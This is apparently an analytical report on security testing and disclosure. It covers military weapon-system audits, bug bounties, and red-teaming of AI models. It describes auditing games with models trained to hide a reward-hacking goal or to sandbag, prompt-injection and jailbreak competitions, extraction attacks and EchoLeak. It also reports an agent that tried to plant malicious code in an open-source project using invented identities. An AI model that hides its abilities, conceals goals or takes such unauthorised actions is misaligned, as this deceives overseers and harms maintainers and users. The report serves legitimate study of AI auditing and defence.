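The opposite belief, that hiding source code protects a program, is also in doubt. Vendors of proprietary software usually distribute a compiled version, which a computer can run but people find very hard to read. Skilled attackers have always been able to reverse-engineer it, at considerable expense. In their April post, Anthropic's testers wrote that Mythos could reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program and search it for flaws, and that they had found vulnerabilities this way in closed-source browsers and operating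 systems.

In Anderson's terms, such a tool lowers λ, the factor by which hidden code slows an attacker down. The size of the reduction is unknown because Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the same search with and without the original code. Anthropic's disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers closed-source software only where the company has permission to test it. Attackers will search without permission, so they may examine compiled programs thoroughly before friendly testers do.

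A closed AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is better hidden than a compiled program, because its users never receive a copy to take apart. That advantage disappears if the military puts the model into a drone or missile and an enemy recovers the wreckage. The enemy may then have the weights, depending on how well the manufacturer protected the hardware, and can study them for as long as it likes.

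## What tests of closed military and intelligence systems found

People outside government cannot freely examine a missile's control software or a classified network for flaws, the way they could with most of the software in the studies above. The public learns about flaws in these systems from auditors who read secret test reports, from a few programmes that give outsiders access, and from leaks. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software, because tests of military AI are few and recent.

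### Weapon systems

The fullest public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's auditors read reports by the Defense Department's own test teams on selected systems tested between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes, but did not attack any weapons themselves.

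Nearly every major programme the department tested in those years had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet.

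Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed while deliberately making its activity conspicuous. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators weren't suspicious because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system raised an alarm about the intruders, but operators had stopped paying attention to its warning because it was always red.

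The teams found these flaws in tests that mostly lasted between a few days and a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours. Teams therefore looked for the easiest way in and left much of the system unexamined. A foreign intelligence service can spend years on the same weapon. By Anderson's reasoning, the extra time alone would probably let it find flaws the test teams missed.

Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had received design information that an enemy would not have. Test organisations and NSA officials answered that an enemy has more money and no deadline, and that the extra information helps a short test simulate a more capable attacker. The same reasoning supports giving friendly testers white-box access to a closed AI model, even if its likely attackers would have only black-box access.

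Commercial secrecy also limited the tests. Officials at one test agency told GAO that they could not fully assess a weapon system because parts of its network and data were proprietary. The system used the contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Military testers could face the same obstacle with an AI model that runs on its developer's computers, unless the contract gives them access.

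GAO's findings don't show how many weapons in service had serious flaws, because the nine programmes were not a representative sample and the tests covered weapons still in development. The builders may have fixed some of the flaws before troops received the weapons. But some older weapons had entered service before the department began testing for such flaws.

### Flaws that people knew about

Programmes did not always fix the flaws they were told about. One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system again. Officials said they had identified a solution but nobody had implemented it, and they blamed the contractor. Another team got in through ten vulnerabilities that earlier tests had identified.

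Public embarrassment might have made the first programme act sooner, but full publication would have shown adversaries 19 unrepaired vulnerabilities in a weapon. The second test found that repairs had been neglected without revealing the vulnerabilities to adversaries. A contract with a repair deadline could require such a retest before the contractor is paid.

Secrecy also kept information from people inside the department who needed it. Officials told GAO that they typically classify vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher. The staff who assessed weapons for the defense secretary's office could not share specific vulnerabilities with other programmes. Officials responsible for one heavily connected weapon did not know the weaknesses of the systems it exchanged data with. Some operators lacked the clearance to read about threats to their own equipment, and some Navy ships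 had nowhere to store the classified documents.

Experts told GAO that flawed designs could reappear in new weapons because designers did not know they had caused vulnerabilities elsewhere. This supports critics of secrecy more directly than a count of flaws would, because secrecy can cause the department to build the same flaw twice. But the department could solve the problem by telling more people with clearances about these flaws. GAO considered the fear of espionage justified, given past thefts from defence contractors.

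Congress had ordered the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. In a follow-up report in March 2021, GAO found that programmes were carrying out more assessments than before. But three of the five contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the department signed them. A contractor with no such requirements in its contract can charge extra for security repairs or argue that it isn't responsible for them.

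The department has also been slow to repair its ordinary computers. In June 2026 the inspector general of the department, which is also called the Department of War, reviewed 12 public reports that the inspector general's office had issued in the previous seven years (DoW OIG, 2026). The reports described recurring failures to scan networks, deal with the vulnerabilities found and install patches on time. The Air Force had not always dealt with critical vulnerabilities. The agency that runs much of the department's communications had offered staff a phone app with a vulnerability listed in a government database since August 2020.

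The 12 reports made 41 recommendations about vulnerabilities and patches. The department had carried out 35 to the auditors' satisfaction, and six were still open. Officials do respond to auditors, but similar failures kept appearing in other parts of the department. The reports also show that an agency can publicly admit it patches slowly without revealing which machines are vulnerable. However, DoW OIG blacked out some findings from April 2025 on how well the department's organisations scanned and patched their systems.

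Judging by their titles, none of the 12 reports was about AI models. The delays would still affect a closed model on a military network, where someone in the department has to install each corrected version.

### Letting outsiders in

In 2016, the Department of Defense paid outsiders to look for flaws for the first time, in a trial called Hack the Pentagon. The trial ran from April 18 to May 12 on five public websites, including defense.gov (Iriarte, 2016, *DoD announces "Hack the Pentagon" results and future cybersecurity plans*). The company HackerOne recruited 1,410 participants and sorted their reports. According to a department account, the first report arrived after 13 minutes, and 138 of the 1,189 reports described real and distinct vulnerabilities.

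The trial cost $150,000, and about half went to the hackers, so each valid report earned a little over $500 on average. Ash Carter, then the defense secretary, said in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations* that the department had fixed all 138 vulnerabilities little more than a month after the trial ended.

That is a much better record than 1 repair out of 20. But a website is far easier to change than a weapon, and the team responsible was repairing flaws as the reports came in. HackerOne also saved officials from reading more than a thousand invalid or repeated reports. The trial shows that outsiders can help a military organisation when someone has the time and authority to act on what they find. It provides little evidence about secret systems, because the participants attacked websites that any foreign government could already reach.

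Carter followed the trial with a Department of Defense policy that told anyone who found a flaw in one of the department's websites how to report it legally. In January 2021 the department extended the policy to all its publicly accessible information systems. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page promises researchers a safe harbor, meaning the department won't pursue those who follow the rules. The rules have also required researchers to get written permission before publishing anything, so the program uses private reporting with no disclosure deadline.

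Outsiders had submitted 59,698 vulnerabilities by April 2026, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026). The centre had processed 33,086 reports as actionable, or about 55%. Its 2024 fact sheet, *Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP)*, put the number fixed at more than 28,000. That is about 85% of the actionable reports up to April 2026, without counting any fixes made after the fact sheet.

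Private reporting can therefore lead to thousands of repairs without a threat to publish. The totals don't include repair times, so they can't show whether a deadline would have sped up the repairs. The department's public systems may also still have serious flaws. In April 2026 the centre honoured a researcher who found an unprotected interface that gave out usernames and scrambled passwords, including those of administrators.

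The paid competitions have a less certain future. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records that the centre took over Hack the Pentagon after the department dissolved the Defense Digital Service, which had started it. The centre has asked for money in the fiscal year 2028 budget cycle.

### Mythos on classified systems

In June 2026, a US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies and Anthropic had tested the company's Mythos AI model on highly sensitive government computer systems as part of Project Glasswing. According to the report, which SecurityWeek carried as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official, who spoke anonymously, added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

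Senator Mark Warner had given a more dramatic account at a hearing on June 11, saying that the model had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

Warner, repeating what someone had told him, made a broader claim than the official, who spoke anonymously. Breaking into a system takes a working exploit, and "almost all" implies a count that nobody has published, so the official's narrower account is safer to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) described the work as a red-team exercise in which the agencies examined their own networks, and noted that nobody claimed an outsider had broken in.

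Critics of secrecy can point out that a new tester quickly found vulnerabilities in these systems even though they had professional defenders. Opponents of publication can answer that the agencies learned of the flaws privately, without publishing a description that foreign intelligence services could read. Both points support bringing in more testers under confidentiality.

The case would be weaker evidence for the critics if the agencies already knew about some of the vulnerabilities. That is quite possible, given GAO's experience with weapons. Neither Warner nor the official said whether the vulnerabilities were new, how severe they were, whether anyone had since fixed them, or whether the testers had given Mythos access to the networks or the source code.

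The speed of the search may be the wrong thing to measure, although it attracted most of the attention. A test official had told GAO that the time taken to break a password means little, because a determined adversary can spend months or years on it. A search that takes hours is still important because an agency, or a rival with a similar tool, can repeat it after every update.

A government directive of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, which led Anthropic to switch both off for all its customers. More than 100 security specialists protested in a letter, arguing that tools that can find and exploit flaws are already common. They said the Mythos models were good at this work but "not uniquely good at these tasks." If so, a foreign intelligence service that gets into a classified network may be able to find some of the same vulnerabilities with another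 model.

Warner used the episode to argue for mandatory tests of advanced models before their release. He treated it as evidence of what an AI model can do to other software, which is a different question from whether the model itself contains flaws.

### Tests of AI for military use

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has asked groups of people to look for flaws in AI models. It ran an exercise with cash rewards in the spring of 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. On January 2, 2025, it announced the results of a second trial, run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military's medical services, tested three popular language models.

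The participants tested the models on two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinicians' notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. DefenseScoop reported that they produced over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* overstated this as more than 800 vulnerabilities. In Hack the Pentagon, only about one report in nine described a valid and distinct vulnerability, so the number of raw findings is a poor guide to how many problems a developer has to fix.

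Medical staff bring different knowledge to testing than the hackers of 2016 did. A security specialist who knows many ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards may not notice that a summary has left out a drug allergy, but a nurse probably would. This is a reason to include a system's future users among its testers, even when outsiders cannot take part.

The trial was small compared with what the department would need for battlefield AI, and it involved uses that the department was only considering. The research agency DARPA started a programme called SABER (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*) to test systems closer to combat. DARPA wrote that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown" because the department has little ability to test such systems once they are in use.

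Researchers have attacked AI models in the laboratory, for instance with physical patterns that cause a model to misidentify an object. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) points out that the researchers usually had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy might have neither, and a pattern that works in good light from a fixed distance may fail when the camera is on a moving drone and the target is covered in mud.

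This uncertainty gives some support to people who want to keep weights secret, since an attack that needs the weights is much harder without them, but it is not evidence that military AI is safe. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use. He was especially concerned that an enemy could combine several attacks, a possibility researchers had not fully explored.

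DARPA's SABER program aims to build an exemplary red team with its own tools for attacking AI. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reported that the program would test autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could be in service within one to three years. Such a team could find out whether the laboratory attacks work in realistic conditions without revealing the details to an enemy. But because the department pays for and supervises the team, the team also needs the freedom to report unwelcome results, or officials will ignore it as they ignored the weapons testers.

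### The NGC2 memo

An Army prototype in 2025 is a rare case where the public can compare an internal security assessment with the response to it. The prototype was for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril won $100 million to build it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. NGC2 is not itself an AI model, and the problems in the assessment were ordinary software security failures.

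In a September 5 memo, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that it had critical deficiencies in its basic security controls. He wrote that the Army could not "verify that the software itself is secure", control who saw what, or see what users were doing. An intruder with one valid login might therefore have been able to read almost everything without leaving a record. Mike Stone's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Reuters, 2025) reported on the memo in early October, after Breaking Defense had obtained it.

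Anduril told Reuters that the memo was an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that the Army had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. Chiulli's warning covered both the platform and the outside applications running on it, so the warning and Palantir's statement may partly concern different software. Palantir's shares fell 7.5% that Friday.

Pomerleau's original Breaking Defense story, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, already included the Army's statement that it had reduced several of the risks. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk' as Companies Say Flaws*, an automated news summary from Particle.news, adds that Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said most problems had taken days or weeks to resolve. One application still needed work.

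If the Army's account is accurate, Chiulli's confidential report to people who could order changes was enough to prompt the repairs made before the story was published. The leak could only have sped up the remaining work, though it also let Congress and the public learn how insecure the prototype had been. It probably helped attackers little, because the published passages described general weaknesses in an early version and did not include an exploit.

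Many secret systems lack an official like Chiulli, who had formal authority over whether the prototype could run on the Army's network and was willing to criticise it in plain language. An official with the same information but no such authority might have been unable to get the flaws fixed, as the weapons testers were.

### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office wrote in its 2017 annual report that tests consistently found mission-critical vulnerabilities. GAO cited that report as part of its evidence that the problem was widespread.

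In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its use of contractors. He said the change would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Weapons testing continued because the armed services' own test agencies carry out most of the tests, but the order left fewer people to check whether the tests were hard enough and to tell Congress when a service put a weapon into use despite poor results.

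The earlier reports cannot show whether the cuts have let more flaws through. A fall in the number of reported flaws could mean that weapons had improved or that fewer people were looking for flaws. The office's work had also been growing, as more weapons came to depend on software.

Skilled testers were scarce even before the cuts. Officials told GAO that staff often left for private companies after gaining experience. A 2014 RAND study put pay for the best specialists above $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far more than the department could offer. An AI company could ease the shortage by lending its experts to a military red team, but those experts would then be testing their employer's product.

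### The missing totals

The published results become less complete as the systems become more secret.

| Test | Systems tested | Flaws found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | 5 websites | 138 | All 138 |
| Disclosure programme, to April 2026 | Publicly accessible systems | 33,086 actionable reports | Over 28,000 by May 2024 |
| Weapon tests, 2012–2017 | Number secret | No total | 1 of 20 in one system |
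| NGC2 prototype, 2025 | 1 platform and its applications | No total | Most, according to the Army |
| Mythos test, 2026 | Number secret | Number secret | Unknown |

Outsiders cannot tell whether the worst examples are typical because they do not know how many systems were tested. GAO deliberately did not name the weapons it had studied and kept some descriptions vague, and the department reviewed the text before publication. Congress was to receive a classified briefing with more detail. The public sees documents like the NGC2 memo only when someone thinks they are worth leaking, so bad results are more likely to come out.

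The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Department of Defense knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities in its weapons. Testers can roughly estimate how many remain undiscovered by having two teams search the same system independently and counting the flaws that both find.

Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and a second finds 20, with 5 in common. The first team has found a quarter of the second team's flaws. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 120. The two teams have found 45 different flaws, so about 75 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are more likely to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

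An agency could publish such an estimate without describing any flaws or naming the system. An enemy would learn from it that a search might succeed, but already has good reason to assume that. The estimate would be more useful to Congress than a list of repairs, because a list of 45 repaired flaws doesn't show whether 5 or 75 others remain.

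## Experiments on who finds flaws in AI models

Records of military tests rarely show how many flaws the testers missed. With AI models, researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. They can also vary how many people look and how much of the model each person sees, to test the claim that closing a system keeps people from finding its flaws.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to identify it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the goal of reward hacking, which means exploiting mistakes in the system that scores a model during training. They then trained it to conceal this goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal.

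The game showed that testers can uncover a goal that a model's trainers have taught it to hide, but not how often they would succeed. With three successes in four tries, the success rate for similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access. If one team has less access to the model and one team fails, they would be the same team a quarter of the time by chance alone. The researchers could not repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer.

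The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid some of their ability during tests. The other three performed honestly but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make testers suspicious. Sandbagging matters to governments because a model that hides its skill at cyberattacks could pass a test like the classified US benchmark and escape restrictions.

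The three or four testers first had 160 person-hours, in which they could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not retrain them. They classified only one of the five correctly: they missed one sandbagger and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still misjudged three of the five, which is worse than guessing.

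Some planted flaws may therefore escape even testers who can inspect a model's internal workings. The improvement in the second phase may have come partly from the extra time rather than the extra access. One team's results also can't establish a detection rate. The red team deliberately tried to fool the testers, as a malicious developer might, so flaws that arise by accident could be easier to find.

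Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Retraining a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same retraining sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. An agency that only wants to know what a model can do might not need that proof, but it would need the developer's permission to retrain the model.

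### Black-box and white-box access

In January 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders who can only query a model will miss important flaws. They compared this kind of testing to judging a program without reading or modifying its source code. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss rare failures, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. Testers who have the weights can search for failures more efficiently and study what causes them. They can also retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

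The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Testers can use these to work out where to look and whether a flaw comes from the data or from a decision the developer made.

Developers worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers run any analysis through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying the weights. A developer could also have testers work in a secure room, under a contract with penalties for leaks. Defence agencies already have secure rooms and cleared staff, so they could adopt such arrangements more easily than most customers.

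*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the advantages of black-box tests. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and points out that such access carries fewer risks than deeper access. Black-box results also show how the system behaves, whereas a tester may misinterpret what happens inside it.

Casper and colleagues based their case on earlier research and did not run a direct comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues have since run one, using an AI agent as the investigator because they could start it afresh for every trial. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which an intelligence agency would want to detect. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its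 hidden behaviour. A trial succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of trials. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%, and no white-box tool did as well. On one of the easier groups of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly to conceal their faults, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone. One white-box tool lowered the overall success rate to 22.3% because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

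White-box tools greatly improved detection in some cases. With chat alone, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 trials. One white-box tool raised this to 8 and another to 14. Two black-box tools reached 15.

These results weaken the claim that testers need the weights, but they don't refute it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and often failed to make sense of the extra information. Human experts or a stronger model might use it better. The best black-box tools also required more control over the model's input than a chat window provides, so an outsider with an ordinary account would be closer to the 35.5%. All the main results come from one base model with planted behaviours, and flaws that develop during normal training may be harder to find.

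### Public competitions

Public red-teaming competitions give many people black-box access and pay those who succeed. The company Gray Swan AI ran one in March and April 2025, with sponsors including AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can act through other software) to break their rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed repeatedly.

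The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success, a tiny fraction of what Hack the Pentagon paid per valid report. But many of the 62,000 successes were probably variations on the same attack, so a developer would have far fewer flaws to fix.

A second competition tested whether outsiders could make an agent act against its user's wishes without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

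At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, the chance would be over 99%. So a small team might miss a weakness that a crowd would almost certainly find.

The skill of individual participants mattered as well as their number. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on nine models. A company or agency may not employ anyone who would think of that attack, but a competition can find such a person even if the organizers don't know in advance who it will be.

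Attacks kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition. Participants could keep reusing an attack that had worked, so the steady rate doesn't show that repairs would have been useless. The rates also probably overstate the danger from a single attempt in real use, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly what they had to make the agent do. A real attacker usually lacks this information. Developers have since released newer models, which may be more resistant.

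Although anyone could enter, the organisers kept most of the successful attacks private. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received the full set. The public got only the testing software and 95 attacks on an open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed one. A developer can therefore recruit hundreds of outside testers without publishing what they find. This gives opponents of publication much less reason to object to such a competition, at least when the public can already use the model.

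Sharing the results with more than one company was important because the models shared weaknesses. When Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked on each model. A private report to one developer can leave its competitors' customers exposed, as Kaminsky's would have if he had told only one vendor. The institutes have all the data, so they are better placed than any single company to notice a shared flaw.

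Attackers can use open-weight models to prepare attacks that work on some closed models, though attacks found on one open-weight model almost never worked on the most resistant closed models.

Other public exercises, like the Pentagon's trial with medical staff, have recruited more for variety than for skill at breaking software. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot that enrolled 457 US residents in late 2024 to test three language models for NIST.

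Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red-teaming focuses too narrowly on the model and neglects the software and people around it. They also say that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation has a process for turning findings into repairs. The competitions measured how often attacks succeeded but not how many flaws the companies then fixed.

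### Closed tests by government institutes

Tests by CAISI and AISI in 2025 provide more information about repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access and later tested the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites. The testers first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but further work produced an exploit that succeeded about half the time.

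OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day. It ran the service itself, so the speed doesn't show how long a repair would take to reach a copy on an isolated military network.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It had access to early versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and OpenAI's internal policies. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the rest separately. AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain the filters that monitor conversations.

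OpenAI acknowledged that some of the flaws would have been much harder for malicious users to find without this access. Some of the repairs may therefore have stopped attacks that nobody would have discovered. But an attacker who stole internal documents, or had help from an employee, might have found those flaws too.

By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Anyone developing a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests would now probably trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would ban them before they finished. This protection requires OpenAI to monitor how people use its service, which it may not be able to do on a classified network.

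Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with daily contact at critical times. The company patched some of the weaknesses the institutes found. After one jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. It was still using another jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account. Such a redesign would be hard to arrange through a single report from a stranger, because testers and engineers need to keep exchanging information.

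| Test | Testers | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | Almost 2,000 people | Black-box | Over 62,000 successful attempts |
| 2026 competition | 464 people | Black-box | 8,648 successful attempts |
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | Expert team | Early access, then the released product | 2 vulnerabilities, both fixed |
| AISI and OpenAI's safeguards | Expert team | Prototypes, internal policies and models with fewer restrictions | More than a dozen reports, some leading to fixes |

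The numbers can't show which approach is better, because the crowd and the experts tested different products for different flaws. Anthropic considers the approaches complementary. In its experience, public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find complicated flaws that take deep technical knowledge to uncover.

Accounts of the closed tests come mainly from the companies, which decided what to reveal. The AI Security Institute confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools. NIST, which houses CAISI, said the work had led to concrete improvements but referred readers to the companies' posts for details (NIST, 2025). Neither company published a full list of findings, so outsiders can't calculate what share each company fixed.

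Even so, the closed tests led to repairs without anyone threatening to publish. Giving a few trusted testers deep access can therefore have some of the same effects as publicity, by informing the developer and prompting a quick response. But these companies were cooperative and had invited the tests. A company that found a repair too expensive could have ignored the report, and the institutes' main sanction would have been to stop working with it or go public. Confidential tests also don't warn other customers, who may want to stop using a product until the developer has repaired it.

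### Losing access

Trusted testers also depend on the developer to keep giving them access. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. According to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the model was Mythos 5.1, which only selected US organisations could use. AISI could still test the model later if it gained access, but it would have missed the chance to influence the safeguards before release.

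Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs on a group of models. Mythos 5, the previous version, took 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the results don't represent normal commercial use, but they do show what an outside tester can find in a model that most people cannot use.

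*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 25, 2026) described reports that AISI would not receive new models from either company and that the White House had asked them to wait for an American review. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not name all the models and that the access rests on voluntary agreements. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

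The US Department of Defense could guard against such a loss by signing contracts that give its testers access to a model and every updated version of it.

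## Cases of AI flaws that were reported and fixed

Companies' accounts of confidential tests give few dates and rarely mention what users lost because of a fix. More is publicly known about a handful of AI flaws, because the finder published a timeline, the vendor issued an advisory, or the press covered the dispute.

### Two early disclosures

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, found that they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data word for word, including strangers' contact details. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, after the 90-day disclosure period that Project Zero had made customary. ChatGPT soon began refusing the kind of request they had used. In January 2024 researchers at Dropbox reported a variation that still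 worked, and OpenAI blocked that too.

The model had still memorised the text. Nasr and colleagues pointed out that a developer can block one exploit without fixing the vulnerability behind it, and OpenAI seems to have done this. OpenAI would probably have had to train a new model to remove the memorised passages.

Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* in March 2024. Using only ordinary paid access, they recovered the final layer of weights of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They told OpenAI, Google and other companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. After the changes, developers got less detail about the models' output, so some honest customers lost information they had been using.

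At OpenAI's request, the researchers left out what they had learned about the size of a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three days after their paper appeared, a team at the University of Southern California, working independently, published a similar method and an estimate of that size. Withholding the number therefore kept it secret for only three more days, though one case is little evidence of how often people rediscover AI flaws.

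### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an attacker could send an employee an email that would later cause Copilot to pass confidential material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

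Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, but more problems were found, and it finished the repair in May. Aim did not publish its account until June 11. Aim's technology chief, Adir Gruss, thought the repair had taken unusually long, partly because the type of flaw was new and Microsoft had to find the right people to deal with it. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it said no customer had been affected.

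Microsoft could deliver a fix easily, but its engineers needed about four months to design one that worked. If Aim had followed a strict 90-day deadline, it would have published the flaw in April, while customers were still exposed and could do little except switch Copilot off.

EchoLeak is on the public record partly because of Microsoft's disclosure policy. In 2024, the company began issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. A developer without such a policy could have fixed the same flaw without disclosing it.

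The underlying weakness remained. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In August 2025 the researcher Adam Logue reported another way to make Copilot leak a user's emails, and Microsoft fixed the flaw by late September.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners received it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

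Researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak within days. They got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software, which its safeguards should have prevented, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), though the exact date it first did so is unclear.

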